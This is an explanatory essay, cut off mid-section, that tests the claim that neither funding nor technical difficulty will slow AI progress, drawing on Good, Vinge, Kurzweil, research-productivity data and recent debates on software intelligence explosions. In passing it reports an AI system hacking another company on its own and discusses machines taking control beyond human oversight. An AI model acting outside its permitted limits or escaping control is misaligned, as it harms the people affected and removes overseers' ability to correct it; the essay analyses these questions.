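# The technological singularity and the claim that neither funding nor complexity will slow AI

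## What the singularity thesis claims

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for humans to follow or control. The idea starts from the fact that people already use computers to design better computers. If a machine could do the designing by itself, its successor might do it even better and faster. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers have discussed versions of this idea since the 1950s, and in 2026 several people who run AI companies announced that the process had begun.

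Many who hold this view also believe that no ordinary obstacle will stop the singularity. They expect investors to keep funding AI, engineers to solve each problem however hard it becomes, and the resulting machines to run the financial markets and then the rest of the economy. None of this follows from the original idea, which itself has conflicting versions.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technical change, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress,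 not the creation of superhuman minds.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought in the machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, dates Good's first account to 1959, but the version that people still cite came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs as follows:

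1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore better at designing machines than any person, and can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same again, and so can its successors. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and it leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

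Step 3 contains a small jump. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself, although if people could build it, a better designer should be able to build something better. Step 4 has a larger gap, because the premises don't specify how big each improvement is or how long it takes. If each generation of machine took twice as long to design as the one before, the improvements would continue without ever causing an explosion. Good also considered only design. Making the chips, supplying the electricity and running the experiments are also necessary, and any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process however fast the others become.

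Good thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, but later writers kept his argument, which didn't depend on the date.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularised the name "singularity" in the 1980s and gave the idea a darker tone in a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to intelligence beyond the human level: a single computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He expected that once any of these succeeded, progress would speed up and produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if intelligence beyond the human level arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

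Vinge added a claim about knowledge to Good's argument. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A dog can't forecast what its owner will do next year, and people would be in much the same position with the new minds. Vinge, who did the most of any writer to spread the thesis, also named complexity as the thing that might stop it. In that case, computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate "the complexity of the design work", and the world would have some very powerful machines but no means to push them further.

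In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

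Kurzweil pairs this law with two predictions. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines. He uses the word "singularity" only for 2045.

The word "singularity" now covers three different predictions, although Good's own term was "intelligence explosion". Good predicts a feedback loop, and the evidence for it would be machines that shorten the time needed to design the next machine. Vinge predicts that forecasting will fail, which is much harder to test because technology forecasts often fail for ordinary reasons. Kurzweil predicts a smooth curve, and anyone can check whether it bends. The predictions are also hard to reconcile. Kurzweil's model estimates computing costs as far ahead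 as 2059, which makes little sense if forecasting will fail as Vinge predicts. If Good's feedback loop started, Kurzweil's smooth curve should bend suddenly.

The three writers also differ over control. Good hoped a superintelligent machine would be docile. Vinge thought it would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expects unenhanced humans to lose control of progress, but he regards the new intelligence as a continuation of human civilisation and expects it to serve those who remain unenhanced.

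### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Technical progress could behave like that only if it grew faster than exponentially, since exponential growth is still finite at any given time. People often miss this distinction when they call any rapid change "exponential".

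Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every two years. Its growth is then exponential, meaning the percentage rate stays constant. Ability rises quickly, about a thousandfold in 20 years, but no date on the curve is special.

Now suppose that better AI speeds up the work, so that the first doubling takes 2 years, the next 1 year, the next 6 months, the next 3 months and so on. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

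2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached, and the level goes to infinity at a finite date. (Ability after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*), which is undefined at *t* = 4.) No real quantity becomes infinite, so the process must hit some limit before then, but a feedback loop this strong would produce nearly all of its change in the last few months.

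Shrinking intervals produce that result only if they shrink quickly enough. If the second, third and fourth doublings take a half, a third and a quarter as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no final date.

| Number of doublings | Years needed if each takes 2 years | Years needed if they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years | Years needed if they take 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
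|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.9 | just under 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 10.4 | just under 4 |

The middle schedule is a "double" exponential, the shape Kurzweil claims for computing. He writes that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite, though very large. His singularity is a steep stretch of curve that looks vertical to the people living through it. In his figures, computing went through about 13 doublings before the doubling time fell from three years to two, which is a slower acceleration than even the table's middle column shows.

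Doubling times can also get longer, so that progress continues but slows down. One would expect this if each discovery made the next one harder and machines gave too little help to compensate. In formal models of AI progress, the outcome depends mostly on which of these two effects is stronger.

### Why defenders expect no shortage and no wall

Kurzweil argued early on that when a technology works, people put more resources into it, and when a method reaches its limits, a new one takes over. He thought this had happened at least four times in computing between the mechanical calculators of 1890 and the integrated circuit. Critics of such extrapolations often cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until food and space ran out. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, by which he meant the better tools that each stage provides for the next and the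 variety that human ingenuity and changing markets supply. He estimated that the physical limits of matter and energy were a couple of centuries away.

Kurzweil's model also depends on money, which is not one of those resources. With a fixed budget, his equations give ordinary exponential growth. The growth rate itself rises only because he assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially. Anyone who adopts his accelerating version therefore also assumes that funding will grow this way.

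Vinge argued that each advance in automation gives such a strong competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He therefore concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government feared it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the fullest recent answer to whether a shortage of data, electricity or funding will halt AI before it becomes far more intelligent than people. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *But won’t we run out of data*, they answer "Probably not." They believe that machines that intelligent would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to stop anyone from building them.

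Yudkowsky and Soares argue that general intelligence can run on little data and power, because humans learn from much less data than AI systems do and a human body runs on about 100 watts. They expect a shortage of training data to delay companies only until someone invents a method that needs less. They add that leading AI hardware has become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and they cite a 2024 estimate of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. (Compute means the computing hardware and operations used to train, run or experiment with AI models.) About sixteen halvings over those eleven years would cut the compute needed by a factor of tens of thousands.

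The argument from human brains shows that efficient intelligence is possible, but not when engineers will learn how to build it. Birds likewise showed that flight was possible long before people built aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares fill this gap by pointing out that AI research is much older than today's language models and has often found new designs to get around obstacles. That record is reasonable evidence, but it is of limited use in predicting whether researchers will overcome a new kind of obstacle.

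Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI funding no longer follows its old pattern. In the "AI winters" between the 1970s and the 1990s, public funders lost patience with research that did not produce results. Now the money is private, amounts to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and follows products that sell. They point to ChatGPT, which brought in $3.7 billion in 2024 and was projected to bring in $12.7 billion in 2025. But these figures are for revenue rather than profit, and private investors can lose patience too. The argument establishes that no single government agency can now cut off the field's funding, but not that the funding will continue.

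They also concede that shortages can cause delay and that AI techniques might still "hit some sort of wall", giving humanity a respite before superintelligence arrives. The popular version of the thesis, in which neither a lack of money nor technical difficulty will slow AI down, is stronger than anything they defend.

### The announcement that it has begun

Until recently, even people who believed in the singularity thought it was still to come. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). By November, Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, was describing this as the view of Silicon Valley's leaders.

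Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued the case at greatest length. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) states: "The singularity is here."

Clark begins with a problem familiar to economists, which is that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers while research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort spent on it, has fallen. He thinks AI can now reverse this decline because it can extend and partly automate researchers' labour. Software came first, and he reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In science, he points to AI work on famous open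 problems in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes problem, to viruses that researchers have designed from scratch with AI, and to systems that operate laboratory equipment. He expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years.

Clark borrows Vinge's definition of the singularity but weakens it. Vinge considered greater-than-human minds essential, and thought that without them the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". Clark requires only that AI make science and technology move so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Fast exponential growth would meet that requirement without an intelligence explosion or a final date. So Clark could be right that the singularity, in his sense, has begun, even though Good's loop of machines designing better machines has not yet closed.

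Clark's evidence is strongest on what AI systems can do. His claim that science as a whole will accelerate is a forecast, and the effect on the economy is a further inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) discusses the lecture alongside an IMF staff note from April 2026, which ties the economic effects to how widely people adopt AI and lists energy supply, data centres and organisational changes among the factors that affect adoption. Anthropic's own economists seem to leave the size of the effect open. *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that Clark presented their scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Output is 1.6 per cent above a baseline of $33.5 trillion in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent above it in the substantial one and 32.4 per cent above it in the extreme one.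 The modest scenario would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth.

### Four claims to test

The popular form of the thesis bundles together claims that could turn out true or false separately.

1. Money will not run short. Investors, companies and governments will go on paying for chips, power and researchers for as long as progress requires it. A fall in funding that held the field back for years would count against this.
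2. Difficulty will not win. Further steps may get harder, but better methods and greater effort will outrun the difficulty. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, took the opposite view and called it the complexity brake.
3. Progress will feed itself. In its weak form this says only that AI systems help to make better AI systems, which is recursive self-improvement and is already happening. The strong form is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed.
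4. AI will control the economy, beginning with financial markets.

Readers can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. If spending on AI tripled every year and ability doubled every year, neither funding nor complexity would have stopped progress. But progress might not be feeding itself at all, since the doubling could slow as soon as spending levelled off. Steady growth in AI ability is therefore as consistent with this scenario as with Good's. Control is a separate matter from speed, because owners can keep control of a very fast technology or lose control of a slow one.

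"Control" needs the most care, because people have used the word loosely from the start. In a 1951 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control", but he did not say of what. In an economy the word can mean at least five things, as a single purchase shows. When a teachers' pension fund buys shares in a railway company, a broker carries out the transaction, and dealers set the price through the offers they make. A fund manager decides to put the money into railways rather than shipping. The fund owns the shares on behalf of the teachers. Parliament, the financial regulator and the stock exchange make the rules that govern all of this.

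Software could take over any one of these roles without taking over the others. If a program replaces the broker, the fund still owns the shares and its manager still chooses them. If a program replaces the manager as well, the fund's trustees can remove it, as they could a human manager, and a regulator can forbid them to use it. Owners and rule-makers can normally take the other roles back, at least while they understand what the software is doing and can manage without it. Showing that programs place most of the orders on an exchange therefore does not establish who could stop the trading.

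## Moore's law and the rising cost of progress

Believers and sceptics both cite the history of computer chips when they argue about whether growing difficulty will slow AI. A chip contains transistors, the tiny electronic switches that computers use to calculate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that transistor density was growing exponentially, according to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In its usual form, Moore's law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies treated this doubling as a target, not a law of nature, and spent heavily to meet it.

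Believers in the singularity point out that Moore's law held for half a century despite repeated predictions of its end, while sceptics point out that sustaining it took many more researchers. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about what those facts imply for AI.

### The effort behind each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research the doubling required. Bloom and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, with the same headline figure for chips. They start from a simple piece of accounting:

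growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant. If that were true, a fixed number of researchers could produce the same percentage improvement every year, and 18 times as many researchers would produce 18 times the growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues use a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year from 1971 onwards, which with continuous compounding is a doubling every two years. To measure research effort, they add up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Some of these firms also make other products, so Bloom and colleagues use patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divide the total by the average pay of highly skilled workers. If firms spend $1 billion when such a worker earns $100,000, the effort counts as 10,000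 researchers, even if part of the money went on laboratory equipment. Dividing by pay removes the effect of rising salaries. It also gives less weight to less able recruits, because they earn less.

By this measure, research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level. Transistor counts were still growing at the same rate, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Research effort grew about 7 per cent a year, doubling roughly every ten years. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

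The figure of 18 depends on which research one counts. Bloom and colleagues get 8 with their narrowest measure of the whole industry, 26 with their broadest, and about 350 if they count only Intel. The blog Nintil suggests that the Intel figure reflects some companies becoming worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. That may be partly right, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's estimated research spending in 1971, so much of its increase reflects a new company becoming a large one. Even the narrowest industry-wide measure shows an eightfold fall in productivity.

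A critic writing in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were, and the next doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so the critic saw no reason to be surprised that it takes more people. In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the right question for the singularity thesis, which depends on the percentage growth rate holding steady or rising.

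### Crops, medicine and the economy as a whole

Bloom and colleagues found much the same pattern in most of the other fields they examined.

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| US corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| US soybean yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
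| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease (effort measured by clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one year.

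Exceptions included cancer research, where productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and cotton research, where it rose over the whole period if one includes work on pests and weeds. Research in a field can therefore become easier before it becomes harder, and AI research might still be getting easier.

Chips also look better on the elasticity of research productivity, which measures how much it falls for a given amount of progress. Research productivity fell by only 0.2 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in chip density, compared with 3.4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in productivity across the American economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and companies kept hiring because almost every industry wanted more computing power.

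### Do new technologies reset the cost?

Kurzweil argues from the history of computing that new methods replace exhausted ones. Each technology improves slowly at first, then exponentially, and then levels off. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. The transistor, which worked on a different principle and had until then been a minor component used in radios, replaced them. Kurzweil thinks researchers look for a successor because they see a limit approaching. He therefore thinks the end of Moore's law would matter no more than the end of the vacuum tube did.

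In 2002 he expected that within about twelve years the key features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and that engineers could not shrink them further. The years since 2014 are therefore a fair test of his account. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years, as Moore's law predicts. If the doubling time had lengthened to three years after 2014, the 2022 figure would have been about 47 billion.

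Growth in transistor counts had not slowed by 2022, but counts can rise without transistors getting smaller. The figure of 114 billion matches Apple's M1 Ultra processor, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the rest think it already has ended. By 2019 the smallest transistors were about ten atoms across. Packing them more tightly also makes a chip harder to cool, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

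So far, computing has kept improving as Kurzweil predicted, but not through the new technology he expected. No successor has displaced the silicon transistor, and the chips that train today's AI models are still silicon integrated circuits. Silicon has remained in use past the date he predicted for its replacement because companies spent more and more to keep improving it.

In a broader test of the same idea, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving about every 13 years. Inventors could have kept overall productivity steady, even as it fell within every field, by moving to new technologies, such as from steam to electricity to semiconductors to gene editing. These moves kept the economy growing, but the research needed to sustain that growth still became more expensive.

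### Thorstad's argument from harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad uses this evidence against a strong version of the singularity thesis, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that very fast growth would then last long enough to carry them so far beyond it. World population shows the danger of assuming that fast growth will last. In 1960, when population growth was still speeding up, a famous model implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

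In his first main argument, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and the rest are warier and live deeper. Drug companies, for example, won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad accepts that machines could master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people can, but he argues that the problem would remain because the easy discoveries have already been made. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement becomes very large over many rounds.

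Thorstad's second argument concerns bottlenecks. Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine can do nine hours of the work almost instantly. The rest still takes an hour, so the job gets done at most ten times faster. AI research depends on software, chips, factories, mines and power stations, and Thorstad thinks it is implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

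That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. A fixed bottleneck limits the total speed-up, but the limit may be high, and even a tenfold speed-up in AI research would be a drastic change. Chip makers also kept to their two-year schedule for decades despite several of these obstacles, including heat and the price of factories. But they needed time and money to do so, and an intelligence explosion would leave much less time.

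Thorstad also questions whether growth in hardware amounts to growth in intelligence. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, similarly notes that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has not fundamentally changed human existence. If AI ability follows the same pattern, even an unbroken Moore's law would produce steady improvement rather than an explosion.

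### The reply: researchers that multiply

Thorstad's fishing argument is about how much work each discovery takes, but the speed of progress also depends on how much work researchers can do. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, base their reply on this second factor in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They separate a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer a mathematical model and evidence that AI could supply research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

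*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought paper that Davidson co-wrote, gives an example of how this could happen. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the last. Ideas are getting harder to find, but the workforce doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and all of them together fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the intervals are 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

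Moore's law looks surprisingly favourable to Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's view by this standard. Each doubling of transistor counts took only about 14 per cent more researchers than the last, far below the 100 per cent at which progress would start to slow. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, it would have taken a little over half as long as the one before. The American economy as a whole is evidence against their view, since Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of its productivity needs roughly ten times as much research as the last. So we can't tell from falling research productivity alone whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down.

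In an online discussion of the paper, a critic questioned whether running more copies of an AI adds research effort, since two copies, unlike two new employees, share the same training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less able people. The critic agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini conceded that doubling the number of copies might not exactly double the effort, but he expected it to come close.

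Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years the number would be many millions. Those copies would still have to share a fixed supply of hardware for their experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought responds that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient and could continue to do so. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the savings would arrive quickly enough to overcome these bottlenecks.

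The available measurements don't settle the matter. Forethought cites an estimate for computer vision in which each doubling of total past research brought 1.4 doublings in software efficiency. Anything above 1 would favour acceleration, but the estimate's uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4, and the central estimate for computer chess is only 0.8. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software progress are rare. Research effort is also hard to measure, because ideas move between fields and from universities to companies. For these reasons, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for controlled tests instead of further estimates from old data.

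The history of chips doesn't provide such a test. Computers helped to design their successors, but people still did most of the research, and the number of researchers grew because companies could afford to hire them. The history shows that each researcher made slower progress as the work got harder, and that companies offset this for decades by spending more on research. Bloom and colleagues' equation gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if the industry had held its research effort at the 1971 level. Chips in 2014 would have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about 3 million times as many, and each doubling would have been taking about eight years by then.

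## The 2011 dispute over the complexity brake

Faster chips don't make a computer more intelligent unless someone also writes software that can use the extra speed. In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the software would delay the singularity for a very long time. Their essay in *MIT Technology Review*, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, played on the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. Fifteen years later, several of each side's claims can be checked.

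### Allen and Greaves's argument

Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity "might one day occur". They attacked Kurzweil's date of 2045, and their argument runs as follows:

1. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes past progress. It is not a law of physics, so the pattern may stop at any time.
2. Even if hardware keeps improving, a singularity also needs much better software. Running existing programs faster is not enough.
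3. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and researchers have barely begun to acquire one.
4. Such understanding advances irregularly, and each further step is harder than the last.
5. Researchers are therefore very unlikely to have the software by 2045.

Step 4 is the complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's observation that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, so anyone who understands one understands them all. However, they thought evolution and experience had refined every circuit in the brain individually, and that closer study kept revealing more variation.

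The economist Arnold Kling, in his blog post *The Complexity Brake*, thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that Newton had made a hopelessly complicated world simpler. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both have happened often in science, so the complexity brake is at most a tendency, and a single good theory can weaken it for a while.

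Step 3 simplifies the full argument. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the essay covers three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying a brain, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. They argued that copying would fail because even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave. They thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch, and they expected the brake to slow it too.

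They had little evidence for that last judgement. AI Impacts points out that the essay gives no measure of how fast brain science or AI was advancing, or of how far either had to go. The essay did have a good example of how limited AI was. According to *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the essay, Allen noted that existing programs could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One participant suspected that once a program could do so, human-level AI would be close.

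### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered the complaint that his law isn't a physical one by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, which also describe large numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can forecast the path of one gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He thought technology worked the same way, with unpredictable projects adding up to a smooth curve. The comparison makes his law seem better supported than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil had only the curve. Research projects also copy one another and compete for the same money, so their successes and failures don't reliably cancel out.

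Kurzweil repeated his history of vacuum tubes and transistors in answer to the point that such laws can stop working. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints much of the exchange, objected that he seemed to infer that every future problem would be solved because past ones had been.

Kurzweil's most original answer was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If every circuit had its own design, as Allen and Greaves suggested, the full design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only tens of millions of bytes of relevant information by Kurzweil's estimate. At 50 million bytes, each byte would have to account for two million connections. He concluded that the brain must repeat itself on a huge scale, and estimated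 that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a basic pattern-recognising mechanism. Learning adds a great deal of information afterwards, but an AI system can learn too.

The biologist P. Z. Myers had already attacked this use of the genome in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He argued that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design, because a growing embryo adds information that its DNA does not specify. The brain emerges as cells respond to their neighbours and surroundings.

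Myers's objection weakens Kurzweil's argument but doesn't refute it. A short set of instructions may be enough to produce a brain, but the result can still be very hard to understand. For example, the program that trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is tiny compared with the finished model, yet engineers who know every line of the program still can't fully explain how the model works. The genome argument therefore gives Kurzweil some support on how hard a mind is to build, but much less on how hard it is to understand.

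Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He hoped that brain research would suggest useful methods to AI researchers, and remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain does similar things.

### What language models settled

That remark turned out to matter more than the point about the genome. A language model starts as a large network of random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly gives it a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Nobody programs in a theory of grammar or human thought, or any facts about tightropes. Yet models trained largely in this way now easily answer Allen's tightrope question and much harder ones. They also write software and do a good deal of professional office work.

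Step 3 was therefore wrong. Engineers built software with abilities that Allen and Greaves considered distant, without the understanding of cognition that the two considered necessary. Cannon (2011) had made this objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, within days of the essay. But Cannon expected scanning to make this possible by letting people simulate systems they didn't understand, and Kurzweil expected help from brain research. Today's networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but most of their abilities come from enormous amounts of text and compute.

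The failure of step 3 doesn't show that Kurzweil's date is right. Allen and Greaves also wrote that conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". Language models fit that description, and their arrival was good luck for Kurzweil's side of the argument.

If engineers can build capable AI without understanding the brain, the difficulty of brain science no longer determines how fast AI advances. The complexity brake can then slow AI only if building better systems also gets harder with each step, as research on chips and crops did. The most developed recent argument that it does comes from someone who builds AI systems.

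### Lambert's three frictions

Nathan Lambert is an AI researcher who helped train the Tülu 3 language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 post in his newsletter *Interconnects*, he accepts that AI models have become central to making new ones. He doubts that this will cause an explosion, which he thinks would require that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects it to lose efficiency in three ways.

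The research that AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can run repeated experiments to lower a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, and Andrej Karpathy's tool autoresearch already lets agents do this. But a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. An earlier post, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), describes how a small set of examples meant to teach Tülu 3 to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that a search for a higher score would not have produced.

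Adding more agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher who directs three or four agents gains a lot, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, which is what worried the critic about a company staffed entirely by copies of Ava.

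Lambert's remaining source of friction is office politics. Full-scale experiments use computing resources worth billions of dollars, and each company's top executives decide who gets them. He thinks this slows progress only slightly, and mentions it mainly because it makes companies unlikely to let AI systems run the largest experiments by themselves. This safeguard lasts only while executives want it, and a company that feared losing a race could abandon it.

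Lambert presents all this as support for the complexity brake, but only the first friction resembles Allen's idea. The other two are about organising work, and would apply even if the science were easy. Lambert also quotes a Wikipedia passage that describes Allen's idea, then cites a fall in patents per person since the nineteenth century and the historian Joseph Tainter's theory of why societies collapse. Neither was part of Allen's argument, and Lambert called the passage "a bit of an extreme case" in 2025.

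He predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He doesn't say on what measure, so the prediction is hard to check, because the same improvement can look linear on one test and exponential on another. One of his readers gave a reason to expect more. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so models can produce almost unlimited training material of their own. That is a good reply for those fields, but it helps less where only a person, or years of use, can show whether the work was good.

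### Amdahl's law

To explain why more agents bring less and less, Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design that makes Thorstad's point about bottlenecks exact. It gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

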